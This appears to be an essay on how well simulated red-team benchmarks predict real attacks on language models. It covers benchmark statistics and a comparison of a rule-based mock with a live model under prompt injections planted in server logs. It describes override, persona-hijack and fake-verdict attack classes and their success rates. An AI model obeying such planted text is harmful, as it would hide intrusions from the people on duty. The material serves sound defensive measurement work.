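# Validity of simulated red-team benchmarks for language models

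## The parts of a red-team test and what can stand in for them

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues) traces the term to the US military of the 1960s, where a "red team" represented the Soviet Union and a "blue team" the United States. Computer security specialists took up the practice, and companies that build large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) now attack their own models before release. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines AI red teaming as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system.

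Red-team tests used to produce a list of weaknesses. Increasingly they produce an attack success rate, the share of attack trials that the test scores as successful. Thirty successes in 120 trials make a rate of 25%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers routinely use such rates to claim that one system is safer than another, or that a fix worked. The rate describes only the trials behind it, so applying it to real attacks is a prediction. Most benchmarks (standard sets of trials that anyone can run on any model) replace some part of the real situation with something cheaper or safer. How well the prediction holds depends on which part the tester replaced, and with what.

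### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request to make the model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user, who plants text in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to redirect the model's behaviour.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections this way, by who is attacking whom. NIST instead defines prompt injection as any attack that exploits the mixing of untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted party, so a user can carry one out too. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, a guide from the software-security organisation OWASP, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. Dividing them by attacker is more useful for testing. A jailbreak comes in through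 the user's message and an injection through the documents and tools around the model, so the tester has to build different things for each.

An analyst might ask a language model to summarise a night of traffic from a company's server logs. The servers record every request that reaches them, and many of the recorded fields contain text the sender chose, such as the web address requested or the username tried. An intruder can therefore write to the model through the record of the intrusion, without any other channel. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) builds a test around this weakness.

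### The four parts

The target of such a test is the model under attack. The attack inputs are the planted texts. The surroundings are everything else the model deals with, including the other log entries, any tools it can call, and the analyst with a question. The judge is the rule, model or person that decides whether a summary counts as a successful attack.

All four parts of a red-team test affect the attack success rate. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that an observed harm rate depends on the model, how testers try to elicit harm, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling procedure. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

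The substitutes for each part of a red-team test can be ranked roughly, and a test can rank high on one part and low on another.

| Part | In the log example | From least to most realistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | The model that writes the summary | Rule-based mock; a different or compressed model; the live model; the live model inside the finished product |
| Attack inputs | Text planted in log fields | Fixed list; attacks that a program or another model generates; human attackers |
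| Surroundings | Other log entries, tools, the analyst | Scripted tool output; a simulated working copy; the working system |
| Judge | The decision whether the summary hid the intrusion | Text matching; a model with a written scoring guide; human experts |

**Target.** The least realistic stand-in for the target model is a deterministic simulator, or mock, a rule-based program that always gives the same output for the same input. A real model that differs somewhat from the one of interest is a closer substitute. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, a 2026 paper, reports experiments on quantised models, whose weights are stored at lower precision so that they run on cheaper hardware. The paper defends this choice on the ground that groups with little money will run such models too, but concedes that the results may not carry over to other models, especially closed ones.

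A live model is a real neural language model that the tester queries during the test and that generates a new answer each time. Even a live model can be a stand-in for what a company deploys. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) separates the model from the product built on it, and the product from the wider system, which includes monitoring, staff and users. The company's system might raise an alarm when the log assistant's summaries report suspiciously few problems, but the model alone has no such alarm. Feffer and colleagues also found that companies sometimes give expert testers a version without the safety guardrails that customers would encounter.

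**Attack inputs.** Testers usually save effort here by using a curated prompt set, a fixed list of attack prompts that they run unchanged on every model. These attacks are static, meaning that they are written before the test and don't change in response to the target. An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the target or its defence responds. Nasr and colleagues describe this process as a loop of trying, scoring and revising, which a program, another language model or a person can run.

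How much an attacker can adapt depends on what they can observe. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attacker: one who can inspect the model's internals, one who sees the model's scores for possible next words, and one who sees only finished text. The intruder in the log example may see less than any of these, because the summary goes to the analyst. Pandey and Bhujang assume an attacker who knows that a model reads the logs but doesn't know its instructions.

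Tests with strong attackers and tests with realistic attackers measure different things, and both are defensible. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers large computing resources to find out whether a defence can fail at all. Wang and colleagues want limits on the number of queries to a model behind a provider's interface, because a real provider would notice so many queries and ban the account.

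**Surroundings.** A scripted tool returns text that the test's author wrote in advance, regardless of what the model has done. A simulated working copy of a service records the model's actions, so an email it sends appears in the outbox afterwards. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built more than 50 such copies, of services such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and can reset each one to a saved state. The log assistant's surroundings are mostly the logs. Pandey and Bhujang generated their logs with a program, following the format of two public data sets. They point out that real logs contain truncated entries and vendor-specific fields, which could make an injection more or less likely to work. If a simulated environment is too simple, Wang and colleagues ask testers to estimate the resulting gap and report it.

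**Judge.** The simplest judge searches the answer for a telltale phrase. A language model with a written scoring guide can handle answers whose wording testers didn't anticipate, and human experts can handle disputed cases. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the ideal criterion it approximates, which is the verdict an expert with the full policy would reach. Testers want that verdict but have only the judge's. In the log example, a search for the word "benign" catches a summary that calls the traffic benign but misses one that leaves out the intrusion.

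The parts also constrain each other. If the surroundings record events, the judge can check the record and ignore the model's account, as Chen and colleagues do when they look for an unauthorised payment in the simulated accounts. The judge can't make this check in scripted surroundings, because no payment is ever recorded. An adaptive attacker working against a mock will learn the mock's rules, which may not help it against any other system.

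### Why a live model differs in kind from a mock

A mock differs from a real model more than a rough approximation would. Pandey and Bhujang's mock, for example, decides each case with a hash, a fixed procedure that scrambles text into a number. The hash uses five labels (the log entry's identifier, the class of attack, the defence, the task and the log field) but not the wording of the planted text.

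The wording of an attack can determine whether it works on a live model. Nasr and colleagues note that small changes in a prompt can cause large, unpredictable shifts in a model's behavior. Context also matters, because the model processes the planted text together with its instructions and the rest of the log entry, so a sentence that works in one place can fail in another.

A live model also samples its output, picking each word partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved, and the same prompt can draw a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures and with five random seeds. Depending on the model, the verdict changed between runs for 18% to 28% of prompts, moving among refusal, partial answer and full compliance. At temperature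 zero, where the model always takes the likeliest word, it still changed for 5% to 12%. Larsen attributes the remaining changes to tiny differences in hardware arithmetic and to inconsistency in the judge. All four models were small (7 to 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network), so the percentages may not hold for the largest models. A mock could also vary its replies with a random-number generator, but its author would choose how much they varied.

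Test results also become outdated. Providers replace their models, and NIST warns that an evaluation measures vulnerability at a particular moment, so a test of last year's model is a stand-in for a test of this year's. A mock is even more dated, because its rules come from what its author had read about still older models. Pandey and Bhujang based their mock's rules on published findings, and it substantially mispredicted the behavior of the live model they compared it with.

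### Three meanings of "sanitised"

Writers on red teaming use "sanitised" for three different operations, and two of them change the attack inputs.

A tester may drop or soften prompts that a provider's interface would reject. How often benchmark builders do this is unclear.

A tester may also clean a list of prompts for publication, by cutting or rewriting explicit passages and working instructions. Anyone who later uses the public list then runs a different test from the original. Withholding prompts is different, because the organisation still ran its own test with the real ones. Of the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, three shared specific examples of harmful behaviour with the public, and only one of those released its full set of 38,961 attacks.

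The remaining sense of "sanitised" describes a defence. In Pandey and Bhujang's "sanitized" condition, a filter looks for likely injections in the log fields and replaces them with a placeholder before the model reads the fields. The attacker's text is just as hostile, but the target is better protected. This is usually called input sanitisation, and it is unrelated to a sanitised prompt set, which is a list that someone has cleaned.

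Confusing input sanitisation with a sanitised prompt set can lead readers to misinterpret a low attack success rate. Under input sanitisation, a low rate is evidence that the filter works, but on a sanitised prompt set it may only mean that the cleaning weakened the attacks.

### The case for stand-ins

A mock runs on a laptop for almost no money, while realistic tests take far more money and labour. Chen and colleagues say their platform and its test set took 17 specialists more than 16,000 hours over 20 months, plus $120,000 in fees for querying models. Attacks cost money too. According to Nasr and colleagues, one well-known automated method takes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in total, to optimise a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Large-scale testing with people is also expensive.

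A mock also gives exactly the same responses on every run. If the score changes after a developer rewrites the scoring code, the new code caused the change, whereas with a live model the cause might be chance. Other researchers can rerun the test and get the same figures, even after the provider has withdrawn the model that the mock imitates. Simulated environments offer some of the same benefit, because the tester can reset them to the same state before every attack.

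Some testers can't test the model they care about. They may lack an account or a budget, or the terms of service may forbid the test. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reports such terms for several models whose internals can be downloaded. Pandey and Bhujang offer their mock for debugging and teaching, and a student can use it for both without needing permission.

The last reason to use a simulated environment is that many attacks are too harmful to try ethically anywhere else. An attack that succeeds on a real payment service moves real money, and a successful injection at a working security desk could hide an intrusion from the people on duty.

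These are good reasons, but they support different uses. A developer can check whether the test software runs using a mock that is nothing like the model, but forecasting how the model will perform requires a mock that resembles it a good deal.

### Level and ranking

Resemblance can fail in two ways, and some invented figures show how. Suppose that four types of attack on the log assistant have these success rates on the live model and on two mocks:

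| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Attack D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live model | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Mock 1 | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Mock 2 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

Mock 1 doubles every rate but puts the attacks in the right order. Mock 2 gets the average right, at 25%, but reverses the order. Correlation is 1 when two sets of figures rise and fall in perfect proportion and −1 when they move in opposite directions, so Mock 1 scores 1 and Mock 2 scores −1. Mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and observed rates, is 25 percentage points for Mock 1 and 20 for Mock 2, so Mock 2 does better on that measure despite reversing the order. Either measure alone could mislead, and Pandey and Bhujang report both for their own mock.

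Which failure matters depends on the decision. A company choosing between two defences for its log assistant can tolerate wrong rates if the better defence still ranks first, but a company deciding whether to let the assistant work unsupervised needs an accurate rate. Evidence about any stand-in, whichever of the four parts it replaces, must therefore show both whether the rates are accurate and whether the ranking is correct.

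## What can be inferred from a test on a stand-in

According to Kaur, a safety test supports conclusions about a model's behaviour in use only if three conditions hold. The test must have enough trials to distinguish a real difference from chance. Its inputs must represent those the model will receive in use. The model's resistance must also extend beyond the items tested, since a model can learn to refuse one wording of a request and still answer the same request in another tense or language. Adding more prompts of the same kind helps meet only the first condition.

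Kaur also argues against critics who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless. A benchmark can support some claims but not others, and a tester can calculate which before running it.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose the test is ideal in every other way, with a live target, representative prompts, independent trials and a judge that makes no mistakes. The tester runs 520 harmful prompts, the same number as in AdvBench, a widely used public list, and the model refuses them all.

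If the model's true harm rate is p, each trial passes with probability 1 − p, and all n trials pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 520 prompts, the probability of passing them all is 0.5% if the harm rate is 1%, and 59% if it is 0.1%. Kaur calls this the probability of false certification, because the model would appear harmless despite its harm rate. Keeping it below 5% takes 299 prompts for a harm rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%.

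Setting the same expression, (1 − p)⁵²⁰, equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If the harm rate were any higher, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. (Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. This "rule of three" goes back to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal.) The bound is valid but loose, because a service could meet it and still give about 5,700 harmful answers to a million such requests.

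An upper bound doesn't tell anyone how far to change their mind. For that, the tester has to compare two hypotheses. Let pᵤ be the harm rate if the model is unsafe and pₛ the rate if it is acceptable. A clean result has probability (1 − pᵤ)ⁿ in one case and (1 − pₛ)ⁿ in the other, and dividing them gives the likelihood ratio:

[(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

The new odds that the model is unsafe are the old odds multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Kaur sets pₛ at half of pᵤ, citing 50% as the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim.

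Passing all 520 prompts is strong evidence that a model is safe when the harm is common, but almost no evidence when it is rare. With an unsafe rate of 1%, an unsafe model would pass every trial 0.54% of the time and an acceptable one 7.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.073. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model was unsafe should lower that to about 7%. With an unsafe rate of 0.1%, the figures are 59% and 77%, a ratio of 0.77, and the same person should lower the estimate only to 44%.

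To find the sample size, the tester picks a target τ for the ratio and solves for n:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)], or roughly −ln τ / (pᵤ − pₛ)

The target depends on what a mistake would cost. If a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as costly as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds, τ should be 1/100. Kaur arranges the resulting sample sizes as a "claims ladder", with pₛ at half of pᵤ throughout:

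| Claim after a clean result | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The harm rate has a 95% upper bound | any n | any n | any n | any n |
| The odds of "unsafe" fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification is below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of "unsafe" fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
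| The odds of "unsafe" fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough for a tenfold shift at a harm rate of 1%, but at 0.1% they support only the upper bound. SafetyBench, the largest of the eight suites in Kaur's audit, has 2,100 items, enough to halve the odds at 0.1%. However, it is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety and doesn't attack the model.

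A single failure can also mislead. An unsafe model with a 1% harm rate should fail about five of 520 prompts, and an acceptable one with half that rate should fail two or three. One failure therefore favors the acceptable hypothesis by a factor of about 7. If the unsafe model's rate is 0.1% instead, one failure favors the unsafe hypothesis by a factor of 1.5. Kaur emphasizes that a test with no failures can outweigh a single failure, but when the unsafe model's rate is above about 0.27% (for 520 prompts), both results favor the acceptable hypothesis, so this is less surprising than it sounds. One reproduced failure does show that the model can produce a given output, though no number of refusals can show that it is unable to.

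### Where the rates come from

The mathematics here is elementary, as Kaur says. I.e. anyone can check it, and any disagreement has to be about the inputs.

The harm rates are assumptions, because published estimates for leading models are sparse. Kaur concedes that specific percentages depend on these assumptions, but maintains that benchmarks of this size are adequate at 1% and inadequate at 0.01% across the plausible range. The number of prompts needed also depends on the gap between the two hypotheses. If "acceptable" meant a tenth of the unsafe rate instead of half, testing at 1% would take 255 prompts instead of 458. The harm rate also depends on the judge. A judge that also flags borderline answers will record more failures, which can move a category into a column of the table where the benchmark is large enough.

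Kaur's limit of 100,000 feasible independent trials is also a choice. With that many trials, a clean result can't halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000. A laboratory with a large budget could query a model more than 100,000 times, but finding that many independent attacks would be much harder.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes estimating each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model produces the unwanted behaviour in response, rather than recording only a pass or a fail. It then extrapolates from the highest probabilities to the much larger number of queries in deployment. A model that came close to complying several times would therefore score worse than one that never came close, even if neither complied during the test. The method assumes that test queries resemble future ones. It also requires a live model, because a mock's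 author chooses its probabilities.

### Trials that repeat each other

All the sample sizes above assume independent trials, which is the assumption most likely to fail. People who build prompt lists often write many variants of one template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the next.

The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the average number of prompts in a family. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, runs from 0, when prompts in a family are no more alike in outcome than prompts from different families, to 1, when they all succeed or fail together. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of ten with a ρ of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9 and the effective sample size 274. With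 families of 25 it would be 3.4 and 153. Both fall short of the 299 needed to hold false certification below 5% at a 1% harm rate. (This is a rough reckoning, since Kaur points out that the design effect is an approximation about variance and shouldn't go straight into an exact formula.)

The value of ρ varies widely between benchmarks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a value of about 0.74 for maths problems generated from shared templates, but only 0.037 for programming tasks taken from shared code repositories. A score on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from its own template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. The textbook formula underpredicted this growth by 13% to 21%, mainly because it doesn't account for sampling from a small pool of templates. Neither benchmark involves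 attacks. A list that inserts different requests into a few jailbreak templates is probably more like the maths problems than the programming tasks, though its ρ can't be assumed to be 0.74.

Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, examined HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and Garak, an open-source tool that probes models for vulnerabilities. Prompts clustered by meaning in every set they checked, more strongly in Garak's than in HarmBench. They then ran four Garak sets on two small models and found that treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. On one set, the correction changed the two models' success rates from 31% and 21% to 26% and 24%, so most of the apparent difference came from some clusters having more prompts than others. The correction assumes that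 all prompts in a cluster have the same chance of success, an assumption Llewellyn and colleagues suggest relaxing.

Repeating the same trial adds limited information, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between repeated results. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the formula to models that rated the same item ten times. On one benchmark, the correlation between ratings was 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For a deterministic simulator, ρ is 1, so a thousand runs on the same input count as one.

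The unit counted as a trial can be wrong in the same way. An expert who sends a hundred messages, basing each on the last reply, has run one attack campaign, and Kaur counts it as one trial. Treating the messages as a hundred trials would greatly overstate the evidence. In the Claude 2 model card, for example, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that 4 prompts had drawn a response it judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can draw such a response, but nobody can recover the share of *responses* that were harmful, which is what users would encounter.

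### Attacks that succeed against everything

A harm rate also depends on the attack, so Kaur replaces the two harm rates with the attack's success rates, q₁ against an unsafe model and q₀ against an acceptable one. When the attack fails, the likelihood ratio is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, it fails nine times as often against acceptable models, so one failure divides the odds that a model is unsafe by 9. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to do the same, if unsafe models responded harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and acceptable models to 0.05%. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, one failure would divide the odds by only 1.5. Five independent failures would divide them by 7.6, which is still less than one failure in the first case. If both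 rates were 90%, a failure would not change the odds.

Similarly, a success multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by q₁/q₀, which is 9 for the campaign with a 10% success rate on safe models and 1.06 for the one with an 85% rate. Someone who reads only that an attack "works on 90% of unsafe models" can't tell which campaign it came from. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations, and they don't describe any published attack.

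A mock's rules stay the same whether the live model is safe or dangerous, so an attack is equally likely to succeed against the mock in both cases. This makes q₁ and q₀ equal and the likelihood ratio 1, so running the mock adds no evidence about the live model. Any information in the mock comes from what its author put into the rules. If the author based them on good measurements of a similar model, the evidence comes from those measurements.

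With a live target, the tester can measure q₁ using a positive control, a model known to have the weakness. If the attack fails against the control, its failure against the target is little evidence that the target lacks the weakness. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them.

A positive control needs many trials too. If a campaign succeeds in nine of ten runs against the control, the estimated success rate is 90%, but the 95% interval reaches down to about 56%. With a q₀ of 10%, a failed campaign might then raise the odds that the target is acceptable by a factor of 2 rather than 9. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. And if the target behaves better when it detects a test but the control doesn't, the control will make the attack look more informative than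 it is. A mock that always complies can show that the scoring code registers a success, but not that the attack would work on any model.

### Linking the test to the real situation

Even a very large test with a strong attack provides evidence only about inputs like those it contains. Kaur gives a short proof of this, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a model fails on every input of one type and on no others. That type makes up 0.01% of the inputs the tester samples from, but 99% of what real attackers send. A sample of 520 test inputs has a 95% chance of containing none of that type, in which case the model will pass with no failures and then fail 99% of the time in use. A larger test doesn't solve the problem, because for any test size there could be a type of input rare enough to be missed.

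A clean result on one distribution of inputs does not limit how much harm a model could do on another, unless some assumption links the two. Anyone who cites a benchmark as evidence about deployment makes such an assumption, usually without stating it. Kaur's measurements of how far two public benchmarks are from ordinary user queries give some reason to doubt it.

In Kaur's argument, the inputs change while the model stays the same. A mock might respond differently from the live model even to identical inputs, so inferring the live model's behavior from a mock's also requires assuming that the two respond similarly to the same inputs.

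Medical trials often measure a stand-in, called a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour growth, because the outcome that matters, such as death from cancer, takes too long to observe. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, trace the formal validation of surrogates to Prentice, who proposed in 1989 that a good surrogate should correlate strongly with the true outcome and account for the treatment's whole effect on it. Later statisticians objected that an unmeasured factor could affect both the surrogate and the outcome, even in a randomised trial. One response was to compare effects across several trials to see whether treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the outcome.

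The standard cautionary case involves drugs for irregular heartbeats. Patients with more irregular beats died more often, and the drugs reduced irregular beats, so regulators approved them. A trial called CAST then gave 755 heart-attack survivors one of two such drugs and 743 a placebo. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, researchers stopped the trial after an average of ten months because total mortality was 2.5 times as high on the drugs. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes but still does harm. According to the same paper, doctors later made the opposite sort of error by extending the warning to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied.

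For red teaming, the stand-in's result is the surrogate, live attack success is the outcome, and a new defence is the treatment. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for medical researchers, says that validation should show a strong association in individual patients *and* a tight correlation between the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome. In red-team terms, it isn't enough that attacks which work on the simulator also work on the live model. Defences that help on the simulator must also help on the live model. These invented success rates show how a simulator can pass one check and fail the other:

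| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Attack D | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live model, no defence | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| Simulator, no defence | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Live model, with defence | 44% | 33% | 22% | 11% | 27.5% |
| Simulator, with defence | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 25% |

Success rates on the simulator and the live model have a correlation of 1, both with and without the defence, so the simulator ranks the attacks correctly. But all eight of its success rates are wrong, with a mean absolute error of 25 percentage points without the defence and 2.5 with it. The defence also halves the success rate on the simulator but slightly raises it on the live model. A tester who checked only the defended condition would have found a perfect ranking and a small error, and would still have drawn the wrong conclusion about the defence.

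Medical statisticians call the accuracy of predicted levels "calibration". The paper *Calibration* notes that researchers check it far less often than ranking.

The tester can correct the simulator's results by rescaling them only if the ratio of the simulated rate to the live rate stays the same for whatever is tested next. If the simulator always doubled the live rate, for example, the tester could halve its results. But the tester can learn the ratio only from live measurements, and in the table, adding the defence changes it from 2 to about 0.9.

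Mocks are weaker stand-ins than medical surrogates in one respect. Doctors measure the surrogate and the outcome in the same patient, and some irregular heartbeats do cause death. A mock's replies have no causal connection with the live model's behaviour, so there is less reason to expect the two to correlate in cases nobody has checked.

### When two success rates can be compared

Checking a simulator against a live model means comparing two attack success rates, and Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful. They treat each observed rate as an estimate of the probability that a specified kind of attack, on goals from a specified population, succeeds by a specified criterion. *Conceptual coherence* requires that the two probabilities be worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues liken a lack of coherence to a drug trial that compares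 two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, which would be unfair at any sample size. *Measurement validity* requires that each observed rate accurately measure its own probability.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on the same Llama 2 model, in which Generation Exploitation scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The researchers had sampled one answer per harmful request for GCG but 392 for Generation Exploitation, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392. If each answer has just a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another study, added no jailbreak, and sampled 50 answers to each from a smaller Llama 2 at high temperature.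 At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that study had reached 88%, with a somewhat different judge. I think many reported differences between attacks are partly due to differences in the number of tries.

A benchmark's prompts can undermine its measurement validity. In the study that supplied those 160 requests, ten were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break the rules in one case, possibly in seven, and not in two. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence about safety.

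It can also fail through the judge. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of true successes the judge catches) × α + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Suppose attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. On the first system, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of harmless answers, which gives a measured success rate of 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, which gives 46%. The first system looks 14 points worse, even though the two are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both. Using the same judge for every system doesn't prevent this, so Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to report the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method.

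Even a comparison that meets both conditions needs more trials than a clean result on a single model does. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts for each model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance of detecting that drop is 22.6%.

Counting rules and judge errors can also distort the simulation gap. If a mock gives one fixed reply per attack, while the tester samples the live model ten times and counts any success, an attack with a 10% chance per answer will score about 65% on the live model, and much of the gap will come from the counting rule. The judge can also create a gap, because a mock's stock replies are easy to score without error and a live model's answers are not. Suppose attacks succeed exactly half the time on both, but on the live model only, the judge marks 90% of successes and 30% of failures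 as successes, as described above. The test will then show a 10-point gap where none exists.

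## Rule-based simulators compared with a live model

An experiment that Pandey and Bhujang published in May 2026 is the most direct evidence so far on whether a rule-based program can substitute for a language model under attack. They counted one answer per log entry for both their mock and their live model, so a difference in counting rules can't explain the gap they found between the two.

### The live results

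The live model was gpt-4o-mini at temperature 0. Pandey and Bhujang gave it three tasks a security analyst might delegate: classify a log entry as benign or malicious, summarise it, or recommend a response. They crossed these tasks with four classes of attack and four levels of defence, for 48 conditions, and ran 200 synthetic log entries in each. In the 120 entries that recorded an intrusion, a program planted text in one randomly chosen field that an intruder could have written. The other 80 were harmless and would show whether a defence simply called everything malicious.

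A direct override is a command to the model to disregard its instructions. A persona hijack is written as if it came from someone in authority at the security desk. Context manipulation imitates the formatting of trusted text, so that the log seems to end and be followed by an official verdict. An obfuscated payload looks like encoded data, although nothing in this experiment was encoded.

With no defence, the model received the log fields as plain text. Structured prompting put each field inside labelled tags and warned the model not to trust the contents. The other two defences kept the tags. One added an input filter that removed suspicious phrases, and the other added a fixed list of permitted outputs. An attack succeeded if the model labelled an intrusion benign, recommended no action, or wrote a summary that left out the intrusion, played it down or accepted the planted verdict.

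| Attack | Task | No defence | Structured prompt | Input filter | Fixed menu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct override | Classification | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Summary | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| | Response | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Persona hijack | Classification | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| | Summary | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| | Response | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Context manipulation | Classification | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
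| | Summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| | Response | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Obfuscated payload | All three | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pandey and Bhujang put the margin of error on the main figures at 7 to 9 percentage points, assuming 120 independent trials. The real uncertainty is probably larger because all the planted texts in a condition belonged to one class of attack.

### How the mock decides

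The mock's success rates come from earlier publications on prompt injection, dated 2022 to 2024. A hash of each case's labels (log entry, attack class, defence, task and field) seeds the decision. In a typical design of this kind, the program converts the hash to a number between 0 and 1 and records a success if the number is below the stored rate. With a stored rate of 0.9, about nine in ten entries would succeed, and the same entries would succeed on every run.

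### The size of the gap

Pandey and Bhujang compared the mock's success rates with the live rates on each task. The last column below, calculated from the live results, shows the error of a much cruder forecast that every attack will fail.

| Task | Correlation | Correlation squared | Mock's mean absolute error | Error of predicting 0% everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification | 0.22 | 0.05 | 30 points | 13 points |
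| Summary | 0.42 | 0.18 | 27 points | 26 points |
| Response | 0.47 | 0.22 | 22 points | 13 points |

The square of each correlation is the share of the variation in the live rates that a linear prediction from the mock would account for. That share is 5% on classification and 22% at best. Even these figures may be too high, because each correlation is based on only 16 conditions. At that sample size, a correlation must reach about 0.50 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the three does.

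The cruder forecast, which treats all attacks alike, had a smaller average error than the mock on all three tasks. It would be useless for ranking attacks and dangerous as advice, but a simulator built from the research literature should at least have a smaller average error than this forecast.

### A large miss and a near-perfect hit

The mock's worst reported failure was the direct override. On undefended classification it predicted a success rate of 92%, or about 110 of the 120 intrusions, and the live model mislabelled none of them. If the trials were independent, zero in 120 would put the true rate below about 2.5%. (The attack did have some effect on the other tasks, with a live success rate of up to 15% on summaries, so it would be wrong to call the model immune.)

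A company that planned its defences with this mock would have put the direct override at or near the top of its list, because no attack can rank far above its 92% success rate. The company might have written a filter for override phrases, rerun the mock with a lower stored rate for filtered logs, and reported a large improvement. The filter would not have helped on the live model, where the override's success rate against undefended classification was already zero. A persona hijack against the live model would have got about 82 of the 120 intrusions labelled benign. Structured prompting, which takes a few lines of text, cut that to about 18.

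The mock was much more accurate on context manipulation against undefended summaries, where it predicted a 95% success rate and the live rate was 96%. However, Pandey and Bhujang found that it underestimated how often the same attack succeeded once they added defences. Against structured prompting, the live attack still succeeded 75% of the time. A company that checked the mock only on undefended summaries could reasonably have trusted it on defended ones too.

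It is unclear how far these findings extend. Pandey and Bhujang tested only GPT‑4o mini, a small model that OpenAI introduced in July 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), nearly two years before they published. The logs were synthetic, and no attacker saw a reply and tried again. The study also used only one mock, with no attempt to tune it to the live model. The experiment shows that a mock based on the literature can be badly wrong, but not how wrong such mocks usually are. A comparison on a current model could produce a larger or smaller gap.

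### Why the stored rates were wrong

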